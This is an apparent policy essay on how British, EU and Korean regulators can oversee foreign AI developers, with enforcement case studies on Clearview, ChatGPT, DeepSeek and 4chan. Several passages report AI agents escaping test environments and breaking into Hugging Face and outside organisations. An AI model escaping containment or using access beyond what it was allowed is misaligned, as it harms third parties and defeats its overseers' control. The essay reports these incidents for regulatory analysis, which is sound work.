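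The government accepted the recommendations addressed to it, according to the official page for *AI Adoption Plan* (Rees and Dhawan, 2026), but this commits it to less than it may seem. In its *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), the trade body techUK interprets the wording as covering at least AI services sold through the cloud, and perhaps frontier developers later, though the plan does not directly imply that. Britain has changed government since then, but techUK expects the work to continue. The November designations included no AI developer, but a six-month process begun on the day of the plan would not have finished until January 2027.

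The Bank of England has described the danger without naming a company. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, finds that frontier AI is making cyber and operational risks more prominent, and that common technologies and providers are tying financial firms more closely together. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, had earlier used her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) to reject the Treasury Committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. The official position is that AI developers are eligible for designation and that the Treasury will assess important AI providers, but the Treasury has not committed to designating any.

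The regulators might reach a developer sooner through a cloud company. Their rules single out any firm in a critical supplier's supply chain that is essential to one of its important services. If many British banks used an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud, and the regulators treated that service as systemic, Microsoft would have to manage the risk that OpenAI withdraws the model or breaks it with an update. It would need contract terms that let it manage that risk. OpenAI would not answer to the Bank of England, but Microsoft, its largest distributor, would pass on the Bank's questions.

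### What designation would leave out

If the Treasury designated a developer, the regulators would learn how the company backs up its systems, how fast it could restore service after an attack, which chip and cloud suppliers it relies on and how it warns customers about changes. They would also have a contact to call during an outage. The government says that oversight covers only the systemic services a supplier provides to the financial sector, so the developer's consumer app, research and sales to customers outside finance would not be covered.

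The rules also do not test a model for dangerous capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might run for years without interruption and meet every requirement. The regulators' scenarios concern the loss of a service, but a dangerous model causes harm while the service is working. Even the cyber threat to banks mostly does not come through their own suppliers. A criminal who uses a model to break into a bank may be a customer of a developer the bank has never dealt with, or may have downloaded the model's weights, in which case there is no service to oversee.

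The statute is broader than the rules because it does not explicitly limit regulators' orders to continuity of service. A regulator could arguably order a designated developer to test whether its model, acting as an agent inside banks, might move money without permission, since that would serve financial stability. An order to test whether the model could help someone make biological weapons would be much harder to justify, because orders must advance a financial regulator's objectives and the regulator has no biologists.

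Financial advice to the public is another gap in oversight. According to techUK, 26 per cent of British adults use general-purpose AI tools for financial advice, while regulated advice reaches about 9 per cent. A customer who gets bad advice from a licensed adviser can seek redress, but it is much less clear whether a chatbot's user can. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly* that Sheldon Mills, an executive director of the FCA, wants the regulator to consider whether such models should come within its remit. Mills recommended a review lasting three to six months, which would deal with the quality of the advice. Designation as a critical supplier would not.

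Rees and Dhawan's plan also proposes a voluntary scheme in which a qualified assessor would check AI developers against agreed standards, and regulators would accept the certificate as evidence that the banks buying from them had taken basic care. Developers would have a good commercial reason to take part, since the scheme could spare them from answering the same questions from every bank. If the standards covered how a model behaves as well as whether it stays online, British banks could learn something about the model that they would not learn from designation. But a developer could decline to take part, and the assessor would see only what the developer agreed to show.

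## The EU AI Act and developers outside the Union

Once a foreign developer's general-purpose model is on the EU market, the EU's AI Act requires the developer to provide documents that the European Commission requests. The Commission has been able to enforce these requests since 2 August 2026, and by the end of that month it had sent them to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

The Act borrows little from financial regulation. It has no equivalence decision for general-purpose models, so developers cannot satisfy it by following American or Chinese rules. A developer in San Francisco or Hangzhou has the same duties as Mistral in Paris, and the Commission's AI Office supervises all of them directly. The Commission has little alternative, since the United States has no federal licensing authority for AI that it could rely on, as ESMA relies on the Bank of England.

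### What brings a developer under the Act

The Act also applies to foreign companies that sell their AI in the EU (Bertuzzi 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*), even if they have no office there. A model's developer falls under the Act by "placing on the market", which means first supplying the model in the EU in the course of business, for money or free of charge. The method of supply doesn't matter, so Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro would count as placed on the market whether a Belgian programmer used it online or downloaded the weights.

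The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other firms can build into their own products, according to Springlex's *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models*. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* reports that the Commission also uses a rough test, which a model meets if it can generate language and its training used more than 10²³ calculations. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses "systemic risk".

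Every developer of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers must also keep technical documentation, including details of how they developed the model, and give it to the AI Office on request. National authorities can ask the AI Office to request information for them, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A regulator in Lisbon can therefore use the AI Office to seek information from a Californian developer that it could not reach alone.

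Developers of models with systemic risk have further duties. *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) lists risk management, model evaluations, adequate cybersecurity and reporting serious incidents to the AI Office. The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI. Oversight of banks' technology suppliers does not cover most of these risks.

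A code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted its three chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. Bertuzzi reports that most leading Western developers signed it, though Meta did not. Signing is voluntary, but companies that refuse have the same legal duties and must show by other means that they meet them. The code therefore mainly helps companies and regulators avoid disputes about what the Act requires.

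### A representative inside the Union

A foreign developer must appoint an authorised representative in the EU by written mandate before placing a model on the EU market, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The AI Office can then deal with the representative, in addition to or instead of the developer, on all compliance matters. The representative must also keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years. This keeps some records on EU territory, although the developer writes them.

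Under Article 54, the representative must end its mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why if it has reason to think that the developer is breaking the rules. A subsidiary normally has no such duty. A resignation could alert the Commission to problems that the developer would prefer to hide. However, the representative knows only what the developer tells it, and it loses the developer's fees if it resigns.

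Some firms provide representation as a service. Mätzler, who wrote *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, is a partner at one of them, Prighter. A representative of this kind can receive a letter and pass on documents, but it holds none of the developer's money and has no say over the model. The EU has a stricter rule for critical suppliers to banks, which must set up a subsidiary. Developers of free, open-source models do not need a representative unless the model poses systemic risk. This exempts small research groups, but Chinese developers of the largest open-weight models still need a representative in the Union.

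South Korea adopted a similar duty in its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, but limited it to large companies. A foreign AI company with no address or office in Korea must name a local representative if it meets any of these thresholds:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly €600 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (roughly €6 million) in the previous year;
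- an average of at least one million Korean users a day in the last three months of the previous year.

The user threshold covers a popular free app that earns almost nothing, and the total revenue threshold covers a large company whose AI business is still small. A start-up with a dangerous model and few customers could fall below all three thresholds. The EU has no size threshold, so the same start-up would need a representative in the EU before its first sale there.

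The Korean representative reports on the company's safety measures and helps it comply with the rules on high-impact AI. If the representative breaks those rules, the law treats the company as having broken them. But the maximum fine for failing to appoint one is 30 million won, or less than €20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. In the EU, the same failure breaches the Act and exposes the developer to the Act's full fines. A large company would probably comply in Korea anyway, but to avoid a public dispute in a market it wants, not because of the fine.

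### What the Commission can demand

The AI Office has held what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers since 2025. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Office prefers to start with these dialogues and use its formal powers only when they are not enough.

The European Commission's mildest formal power is to request documents and information. *Article 91*, in the Commission's online edition of the Act, requires a request to include its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect or misleading answers. The developer or its representative must supply the information. The developer's lawyers may answer for it, but the developer remains responsible if their answer is wrong.

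If the documents are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model, according to ai-act-law.eu. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the Commission.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission, when evaluating a model, ask for its weights, its source code, the computers that host it, and every level of access that the developer gives its own staff. The Commission may also ask to inspect and change the state of the system while it is running. It can make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the company could see which tests the Commission had run and prepare its answers, or adjust the model before the next round.

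The Commission can appoint outside experts to do this work. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible but may exclude some of the people who know the models best, since developers hire safety firms to test their models before release.

Neither the regulation nor the Commission's list of its powers mentions entering a developer's premises, whereas ESMA can inspect any office of LCH. The omission matters less for a model than for a clearing house, because officials in Brussels can test a model in California over the internet if the company gives them an account, without having to exercise any official power on American soil. India's objection to foreign inspectors would have little force against such an evaluation.

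Laws in the company's home country, such as export controls, could still forbid it to send its weights to Brussels. Bertuzzi notes that American export controls have already led to the withdrawal of a model based on Anthropic's restricted system Mythos. The AI Act does not require a legal opinion like the one LCH had to provide, so the Commission might discover such a conflict only when it asks for the weights.

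### Restriction, recall and fines

After an evaluation or a review of documents, the Commission can require the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw the model from the market or recall it. If the developer offers commitments that deal with the problem, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

The Commission can order interim measures against a developer before it has opened proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. These can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a *prima facie* finding, based on a first look at the evidence, that the developer has broken the Act. Interim measures can therefore be faster than withdrawing a clearing house's recognition, which can take years.

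The effect of an order depends on how the model reaches Europe. The Commission could have Moonshot remove Kimi K3.1 Pro from its online service, but a German company that had already stored the weights could continue to run them. Interim measures against open models are therefore most useful in the days before release.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The fixed sum applies to developers with a turnover below €500 million and weighs most on the smallest. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could owe up to €15 million, or 30 per cent of its turnover, while a company with a turnover of €30 billion could owe up to €900 million. For a large developer, the maximum is a much smaller share of turnover than a clearing house risks under ESMA.

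A developer has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages, though it may attach evidence. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can read the Commission's file under confidentiality terms that prevent them from sharing documents with the developer. The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine. Each formal step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, and the period is paused while a case is before the EU's court.

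### The first requests

The Commission gained these powers around the time that two AI developers disclosed break-ins by their own models. In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during testing, after an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) escaped from its test environment. On 31 July, Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three outside organisations during tests that should have kept them away from real-world systems (McNeil 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*).

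Reports give three different dates for the first requests because officials spoke about them several times. The best-supported date is Monday, 24 August, given by Mätzler, whose firm represents companies that fall under the rules. It fits an interview published on 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. She wrote about the requests on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29 and 30 August, and the Commission made its own statement on 1 September, which AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported. Some later accounts seem to have mistaken the date of the news for the date of the requests.

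The Commission did not name the recipients of its information requests. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) quotes a spokesman as saying that there were more than 30, in the United States, Europe and Asia. That number is a poor guide to how many companies the Commission considers dangerous. According to Euractiv, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including those that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. Only some developers of the most advanced models were asked about safety.

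The safety questions, as Virkkunen described them, concerned these matters:

- how developers protect their models and buildings, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

Virkkunen said that the Commission had not written to every developer because it had been in close contact with some of them for months. A company that received no letter may therefore have already been answering the Commission's questions informally. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had received a letter.

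The Commission has not published any answers to its requests. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, then fine the company if it ignores that one too. On 11 September, a reporter asked Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier about the break-ins. He said that developers should "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not publicly linked a possible recall to particular incidents before.

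The inquiry became more specific in October, when Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relays that report, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission has not named either company as a recipient. Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that one of the subjects was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The panel held a special meeting that day on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

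These requests are a preliminary step, and the Commission has announced no formal proceedings against either company. But when the AI Office thought the documents the companies had chosen to provide were insufficient, it could ask for more under threat of a fine, which a voluntary arrangement would not have allowed.

### The people doing the work

The AI Office's safety unit, which would evaluate frontier models, is small. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* counted 36 people in it in late July. In June, Virkkunen had told the European Parliament that the unit had more than 40 people, out of more than 140 in the AI Office. The counts may differ because of their dates or because of whether they included vacant posts. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

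McNeil reported that the AI Office was adding 38 staff to monitor AI companies. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the evaluation unit and the regulation and compliance unit have 71 people between them, with about 40 more posts expected across both during 2027. The Commission can also draw on the Scientific Panel, a lead scientific adviser (Alessandro Abate of Oxford University), and contracts with specialist safety firms.

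A team of about 40 can read documents from many companies, but an evaluation with employee-level access would occupy several of its engineers for weeks, and new models appear every few months. The AI Office will therefore have to set priorities. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that he hoped it would not waste energy on "niche concerns" and would follow the priorities of the officials who regulate online platforms. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warned it against focusing entirely on cyberattacks and loss of control at the expense of fundamental rights.

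Her concern about enforcement driven by headlines is reasonable, but there is a good argument for starting with the dangers that only the AI Office can examine. National data protection and equality authorities already have powers over a European employer or bank that uses a model unfairly, but they cannot ask to see how a Californian company keeps its agents contained.

Firms that build products on a model can also report its developer to the Commission, and people who work with a developer can use the Commission's confidential whistleblower tool. The tool could be very useful for overseeing companies abroad, because the Commission doesn't need the American government's help to hear from an engineer in San Francisco who knows that a safety report omits something.

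### Models that are not yet on the market

OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke out during tests, and it is unclear whether the Act covers such incidents. The Act regulates models on the EU market, and a model being tested may not be on that market yet.

Constantin reports that lawyers who think the tests fall outside the Act rely on its research exemption. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024) points to a separate exemption for models that serve scientific research alone. If a model is outside the definition, its developer has no duty to document it, limit its risks or report what it did, and the Commission has no breach to punish. Without the research exemption, though, a laboratory might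 have to file papers for every failed experiment.

Once the model goes on sale, the exemption ends and the developer must comply in full. This helps the Commission with a model that was tested in June and released in September, but not with one that stays inside the company, as the model at the centre of the OpenAI case seems to have done. An "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the incident, according to OpenAI's technical report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026).

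Andrš argues that a company cannot assume the Act does not cover a model because it is used only in-house. She links this to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, because that work often takes place entirely inside a company. If in-house models are exempt, the EU could end up regulating older models while the more capable ones that build the next generation escape oversight.

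The text of the Act gives this view some support. Recital 97, an explanatory passage that guides courts in reading the law, excuses a company that uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided that the model is not essential to a product or service for other people and its use does not affect people's rights. A model might fail that test if it writes much of the code for a chatbot on sale in Europe, or if it breaks into a company and reads its customers' files. The research exemption covers only models whose sole purpose is research, and a model that employees use every day for ordinary work has other purposes.

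This reading has two problems. A recital cannot create a duty that the articles do not contain, and the articles tie the duties to placing a model on the market. That market must also be the EU's. If engineers in California use an in-house model on computers in Texas, a court that accepted internal use as placing a model on a market would still have to explain why that market was European. It might reason that the company's European products depend on the model, or that its engineers in Dublin use it too. A developer based in Europe would find it harder to argue that its internal use falls outside the EU market, so the gap in the Act's coverage is widest for the foreign companies that have the strongest models.

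The Act's research exemption also excludes testing in "real world conditions". The Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, and neither company planned for its agents to leave the test environment. A court would therefore probably hesitate to apply the phrase to agents that broke into real organisations, even though the words appear to fit. That would be an odd result, because a careless test would avoid rules that apply to a careful one.

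The Commission has easier ways to get the same facts. Developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so the Act already gives them at least one duty before release. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act. A cautious company might do that without conceding that the law required it, but it would be awkward for OpenAI to argue later that the incident did not concern the Commission.

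The Commission can also ask about models that are clearly on the market. OpenAI's wording suggests that more than one model was involved in the break-in, and if any of them was already on sale in Europe, the exemption would not cover it. A developer must protect its released models from theft and keep their risks under control. If it tests new models on the same systems, with the same staff and safeguards, the Commission can question those safeguards without claiming any power over the unreleased model. The questions Virkkunen has described are broad enough to cover this. This approach would probably get the Commission the information it wants but be a weaker basis for fining a company over the break-in itself.

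If the Commission did impose such a fine, the EU's courts would have to decide what "placing on the market" means. They may refuse to extend the term to a new case, as they did with another legal text in 2015, when they ruled against the European Central Bank's policy on where clearing houses could be located. The EU's legislators could then change the law, as they later did for clearing houses, and require developers to provide information about their in-house models as a condition of selling their released ones.

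## Fines and blocks against companies with no office in the country

The Commission has yet to fine a foreign developer under the AI Act, so nobody knows whether such a company would pay. Privacy and online safety regulators have tried for years to fine and block foreign online companies. Some companies changed their product within weeks, and others ignored the regulator.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company, has copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet, and police forces pay to search them. When an officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, the software finds other pictures of the same face and the web pages they came from. Many of the people photographed live in Europe, and none of them agreed to this.

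The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers companies outside the Union that monitor the behaviour of people inside it. Britain kept almost the same text after Brexit. Under these laws, five regulators found that Clearview had no lawful ground for collecting images of people's faces. All five fined the company and ordered it to stop, and most also ordered it to delete the data.

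| Country | Date of fine | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the order |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million if the breach continued |

The EU fines and the French surcharge against Clearview total about €96 million, and there is no public sign that the company has paid any of it. Clearview says the GDPR doesn't apply to it because it has no office or customers in the EU. It lost the right to appeal the Dutch fine because it didn't lodge an objection, and its chief legal officer called the decision unenforceable.

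Clearview did contest the British fine, and in 2023 a tribunal found that the Information Commissioner, Britain's privacy regulator, had no jurisdiction because Clearview was serving foreign police and security agencies, whose activities British privacy law does not cover. A higher tribunal partly reversed that ruling in October 2025. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, reports that the Court of Appeal then listed a three-day hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026. The judges must decide whether Clearview itself monitors people in Britain and, if only its customers do, whether working for foreign governments takes it outside British law. Privacy International, a charity supporting the Commissioner, argues that only governments can claim that protection.

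The deletion order probably matters more to Clearview than the fine. The company argues that having to delete the data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). A photograph does not show which country a person lives in, so removing only the British faces would be difficult.

Some Europeans have instead tried to hold Clearview's managers personally responsible. The Dutch regulator said in 2024 that it was examining whether directors could be held liable for breaches they knew about and failed to stop. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its executives. A conviction would make it risky for the executives to travel to Europe, much as the French officer in the Lotus case faced prosecution only after his ship docked in Constantinople. Neither effort is known to have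 produced a penalty.

Regulators have had more success with Clearview's customers. In 2021 Sweden's privacy regulator fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) for using the software. Fining customers can keep Clearview from selling in Europe, but it doesn't remove European faces from its database. American courts have more power over the company. In 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement that gives a 23 per cent stake in Clearview to Americans whose faces it had collected.

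### ChatGPT in Italy

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used an emergency power under the GDPR to order OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante said that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training its models on that data, and did not check users' ages. Ten days earlier, a fault had shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations.

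OpenAI said it believed it was obeying the law, but it blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost at once and refunded its Italian subscribers. On 11 April the Garante set conditions for lifting the order, most of them due by the end of the month. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks after it had gone. OpenAI had made these changes:

- it explained on its website what personal data it used to train its models;
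- it gave people in Europe, including those who had never used ChatGPT, a form for objecting to the use of their data in training;
- it let people ask it to delete false information about them, since it said it could not correct such errors;
- it asked Italian users to confirm that they were adults, or over 13 with a parent's consent.

These changes were useful but easy to make. OpenAI did not have to retrain a model or stop collecting text from the web, and a child could pass the age check by pressing a button.

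OpenAI's Italian revenue was too small to explain why it gave way so fast. The company later described a €15 million fine as nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy over the period concerned, which puts that revenue below €1 million. The Garante could threaten only the Italian market, but OpenAI had much more to lose in the rest of Europe. Other regulators had begun asking similar questions, and in April 2023 the EU's privacy authorities set up a joint task force on ChatGPT.

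The Garante announced the fine in December 2024 and ordered the company to run a six-month public information campaign. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it on 18 March 2026.

The Court of Rome annulled the fine but did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the case depended on the GDPR's "one-stop shop", under which a company answers for its cross-border activities to the regulator of the country where it has its main EU office. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Garante's order of 30 March. The Irish Data Protection Commission recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment in February 2024, and the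 Garante decided to fine the company nine months later. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that ended before the recognition. The court held that an unfinished case must move to the new lead regulator whatever kind of breach it concerns, and noted that other national authorities had already sent their files to Dublin.

Until Ireland recognised OpenAI's subsidiary, any regulator in the Union could act against the company, as the Garante did. After that, only Ireland could normally fine it for the same conduct. A country that wants a foreign company to set up nearby should therefore check which regulator will gain power over the company. The AI Act avoids this problem for general-purpose models because the Commission supervises their developers directly.

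Any new fine would come from Dublin, where collection is slow. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that the Irish commission has issued about €4.5 billion in fines, of which companies have paid barely €20 million. Irish fines become payable only after a court confirms them, and companies can spend years on appeals. But the companies have property in Ireland, so the state can eventually collect whatever amount the courts uphold.

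### DeepSeek in Italy

In January 2025 the Garante tried the same emergency power on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot had just become the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. On 28 January it asked the two companies behind the chatbot what data they collected, what they used it for and whether they stored it in China. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them.

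That argument was weak, because the GDPR covers any company that offers a service to people in the Union, even a free one. On 30 January the Garante called the answer completely insufficient, ordered the companies to stop processing Italian users' data immediately, and opened an investigation. The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before. When Cross-Border Data Forum reviewed Europe's generative AI cases in March 2026, it counted one fine, against OpenAI.

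DeepSeek's removal from the app stores made it harder for new users to find, but its website and copies of the app that people had already installed still worked in Italy after the order. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January under a licence that let anyone use them commercially. Microsoft began offering R1 through its cloud on 29 January, and Amazon followed on the day of the Italian order.

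Those copies were arguably better for privacy. A company that ran R1 on Microsoft's servers sent no data to China, so it avoided the Garante's main worry. But the copies would still be a problem for a regulator worried about what a model can do, such as write malicious software, because an order to DeepSeek would not cover them.

DeepSeek did cooperate with Italy's competition regulator, which opened a separate case in June 2025 because the chatbot did not warn users clearly enough that it could make things up. The regulator closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings. The company may have wanted to keep its Italian users, or it may have found a warning notice easier to accept than rules about where it stores data.

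In June 2025, after DeepSeek declined to withdraw its app in Germany, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The act requires platforms to review such reports but lets them decide whether to remove the app, so a regulator using this procedure depends on their cooperation.

### 4chan and Ofcom

4chan is an anonymous American message board. Under Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, any site with enough British users must assess the risk that those users will encounter illegal content, and must keep children away from pornography. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a site up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

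4chan has no office, staff or servers in Britain, but it has an audience there. The American court opinion quoted in Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026) records Ofcom's evidence that 4chan claimed more than 20 million visitors a month, over 7 per cent of them (about 1.4 million) British, and used that figure to attract advertisers.

In April 2025 Ofcom asked 4chan for its risk assessment and got no answer. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025), Ofcom fined the company £20,000 that October for ignoring two requests for information, plus £100 for each further day of delay. In March 2026 it fined 4chan another £450,000 for having no age checks, £50,000 for the missing risk assessment and £20,000 for gaps in the terms of service, plus daily penalties totalling £800 that could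 run until 1 June. With the maximum daily penalties, 4chan would owe about £594,000 in total.

4chan has refused to pay. When Ofcom renewed its demand, the company's lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in Washington in August 2025, arguing that its demands violated their right to free speech under the American constitution. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026. Foreign governments and their agencies are normally immune from American lawsuits (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). The forums relied on an exception for commercial activity, but the judge found that Ofcom was regulating, which private businesses don't do. He wrote that the forums were trying to use American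 courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield", and did not decide the free speech question.

American companies can still resist paying foreign fines in their own courts. Judge Contreras observed that Ofcom would probably have to come to an American court to collect its money, and that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the constitution. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) quotes these passages approvingly. Byrne is hardly neutral, but Ofcom's own chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee in October that Ofcom may eventually have to accept that it won't recover such money.

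Ofcom has one stronger measure left. As long as 4chan is in breach, Ofcom can ask a British court to order internet providers to block the site, or payment and advertising companies to stop dealing with it. Byrne writes that his client has "already priced that in".

### Why foreign courts won't collect the money

When Griffiths (2026) wrote *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 companies, totalling more than £7 million. Two companies had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2 per cent of that amount. Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, says Ofcom began with small, risky sites, most of them overseas, and expects larger firms to pay more readily.

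When a company has property in Britain, Ofcom can get a court judgment for the debt and send in bailiffs. If everything the company owns is abroad, Ofcom first has to find out who runs it and where its money is. Some companies register in places that publish very little about their owners. Ofcom then has to persuade a local court to recognise the British judgment, and the attempt usually fails there.

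Courts often enforce foreign judgments in private disputes. If a Californian company doesn't pay a London supplier, an American judge can help the supplier without taking a position on British policy. A regulator's fine goes to the state and punishes someone for breaking its public law, so a judge who collected it would be enforcing the foreign government's law for it. In 1825 US Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." British courts follow much the same principle, so an American regulator could not expect a London judge to collect its fines.

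In 1892 the US Supreme Court added a test for whether a foreign law is penal. A court should ask whether the law's purpose is to punish an offence against the public or to compensate a person who was harmed. Ofcom's fines don't compensate anyone. Turning a fine into a UK judgment debt probably makes little difference, because the foreign court can still look at where the debt came from.

Treaties do not solve this problem. The 2019 Hague convention on foreign judgments, which now applies in Britain and the EU, covers only civil and commercial cases. Katten's *A Byrne Storm Is Brewing* notes that it excludes administrative matters, so it may not help Ofcom. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it.

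A host country could partly avoid the problem by giving injured people a right to sue the foreign company for compensation. An American court would be more likely to enforce a judgment for compensation. It would still refuse if the judgment conflicted with the US Constitution, which is a serious obstacle when the product is speech, as with 4chan and arguably a chatbot's answers.

Two bills in Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would remove foreign regulators' immunity when they try to enforce what the bills' supporters call censorship, according to Byrne, who campaigns for GRANITE. Had either been law in 2025, Judge Contreras could not have dismissed the 4chan case on the ground he did. If either passes, a regulator that writes to an American company would risk being sued in American courts.

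### When an order worked

OpenAI complied because it wanted to stay in Europe. The same motive seems to have led two larger platforms to accept fines from the British privacy regulator for mishandling children's data. TikTok dropped its appeal and agreed to pay £12.7 million (The News International, *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine*, 2026). Reddit also withdrew its appeal and must pay its £14.47 million fine in full (Wraight, *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn*, 2026). The regulator thus secured about £27 million from the two companies in one autumn, while it has spent four years in court over Clearview's £7.5 million fine.

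A company can also obey the order and ignore the fine. In May 2026 Ofcom fined the American provider of a suicide forum £950,000. Press reports have linked the forum to more than 130 British deaths. The provider did not pay, but Britain still achieved most of what it wanted, because the forum improved its block on British visitors until nearly all of them needed a VPN, a service that disguises a user's location, to get in. Ofcom's *Online suicide forum investigation and review of enforcement powers* (2026) also reports that the major search engines removed links to the site.

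The fine then became almost impossible to enforce. A British court can order internet providers to block a site only while the site is breaking its duties, and the forum had stopped doing so. Ofcom could not get a block for non-payment alone, or a precautionary one in case the forum reopened. Griffiths has asked the Lords committee to consider allowing both, along with court orders that would automatically cover new copies of a blocked site.

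Clearview and 4chan had less reason to give in. Clearview has no European customers to lose and no service to European users that could be blocked. The photographs it needs are on the open internet, so no European intermediary can cut it off from them. 4chan has British visitors but would rather lose them than check their ages. British internet providers would obey an order to block 4chan, though determined users could get round the block with a VPN.

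Apple, Google or an internet provider can block a product for most of the public without help from the company that makes it. Finding out how the company trained or tested a model takes the company's cooperation, which market pressure can secure when the company wants access to the country. The Garante got answers from OpenAI, which wanted to come back, but DeepSeek did not answer the regulator's questions about data and servers even though its app was gone from the stores.

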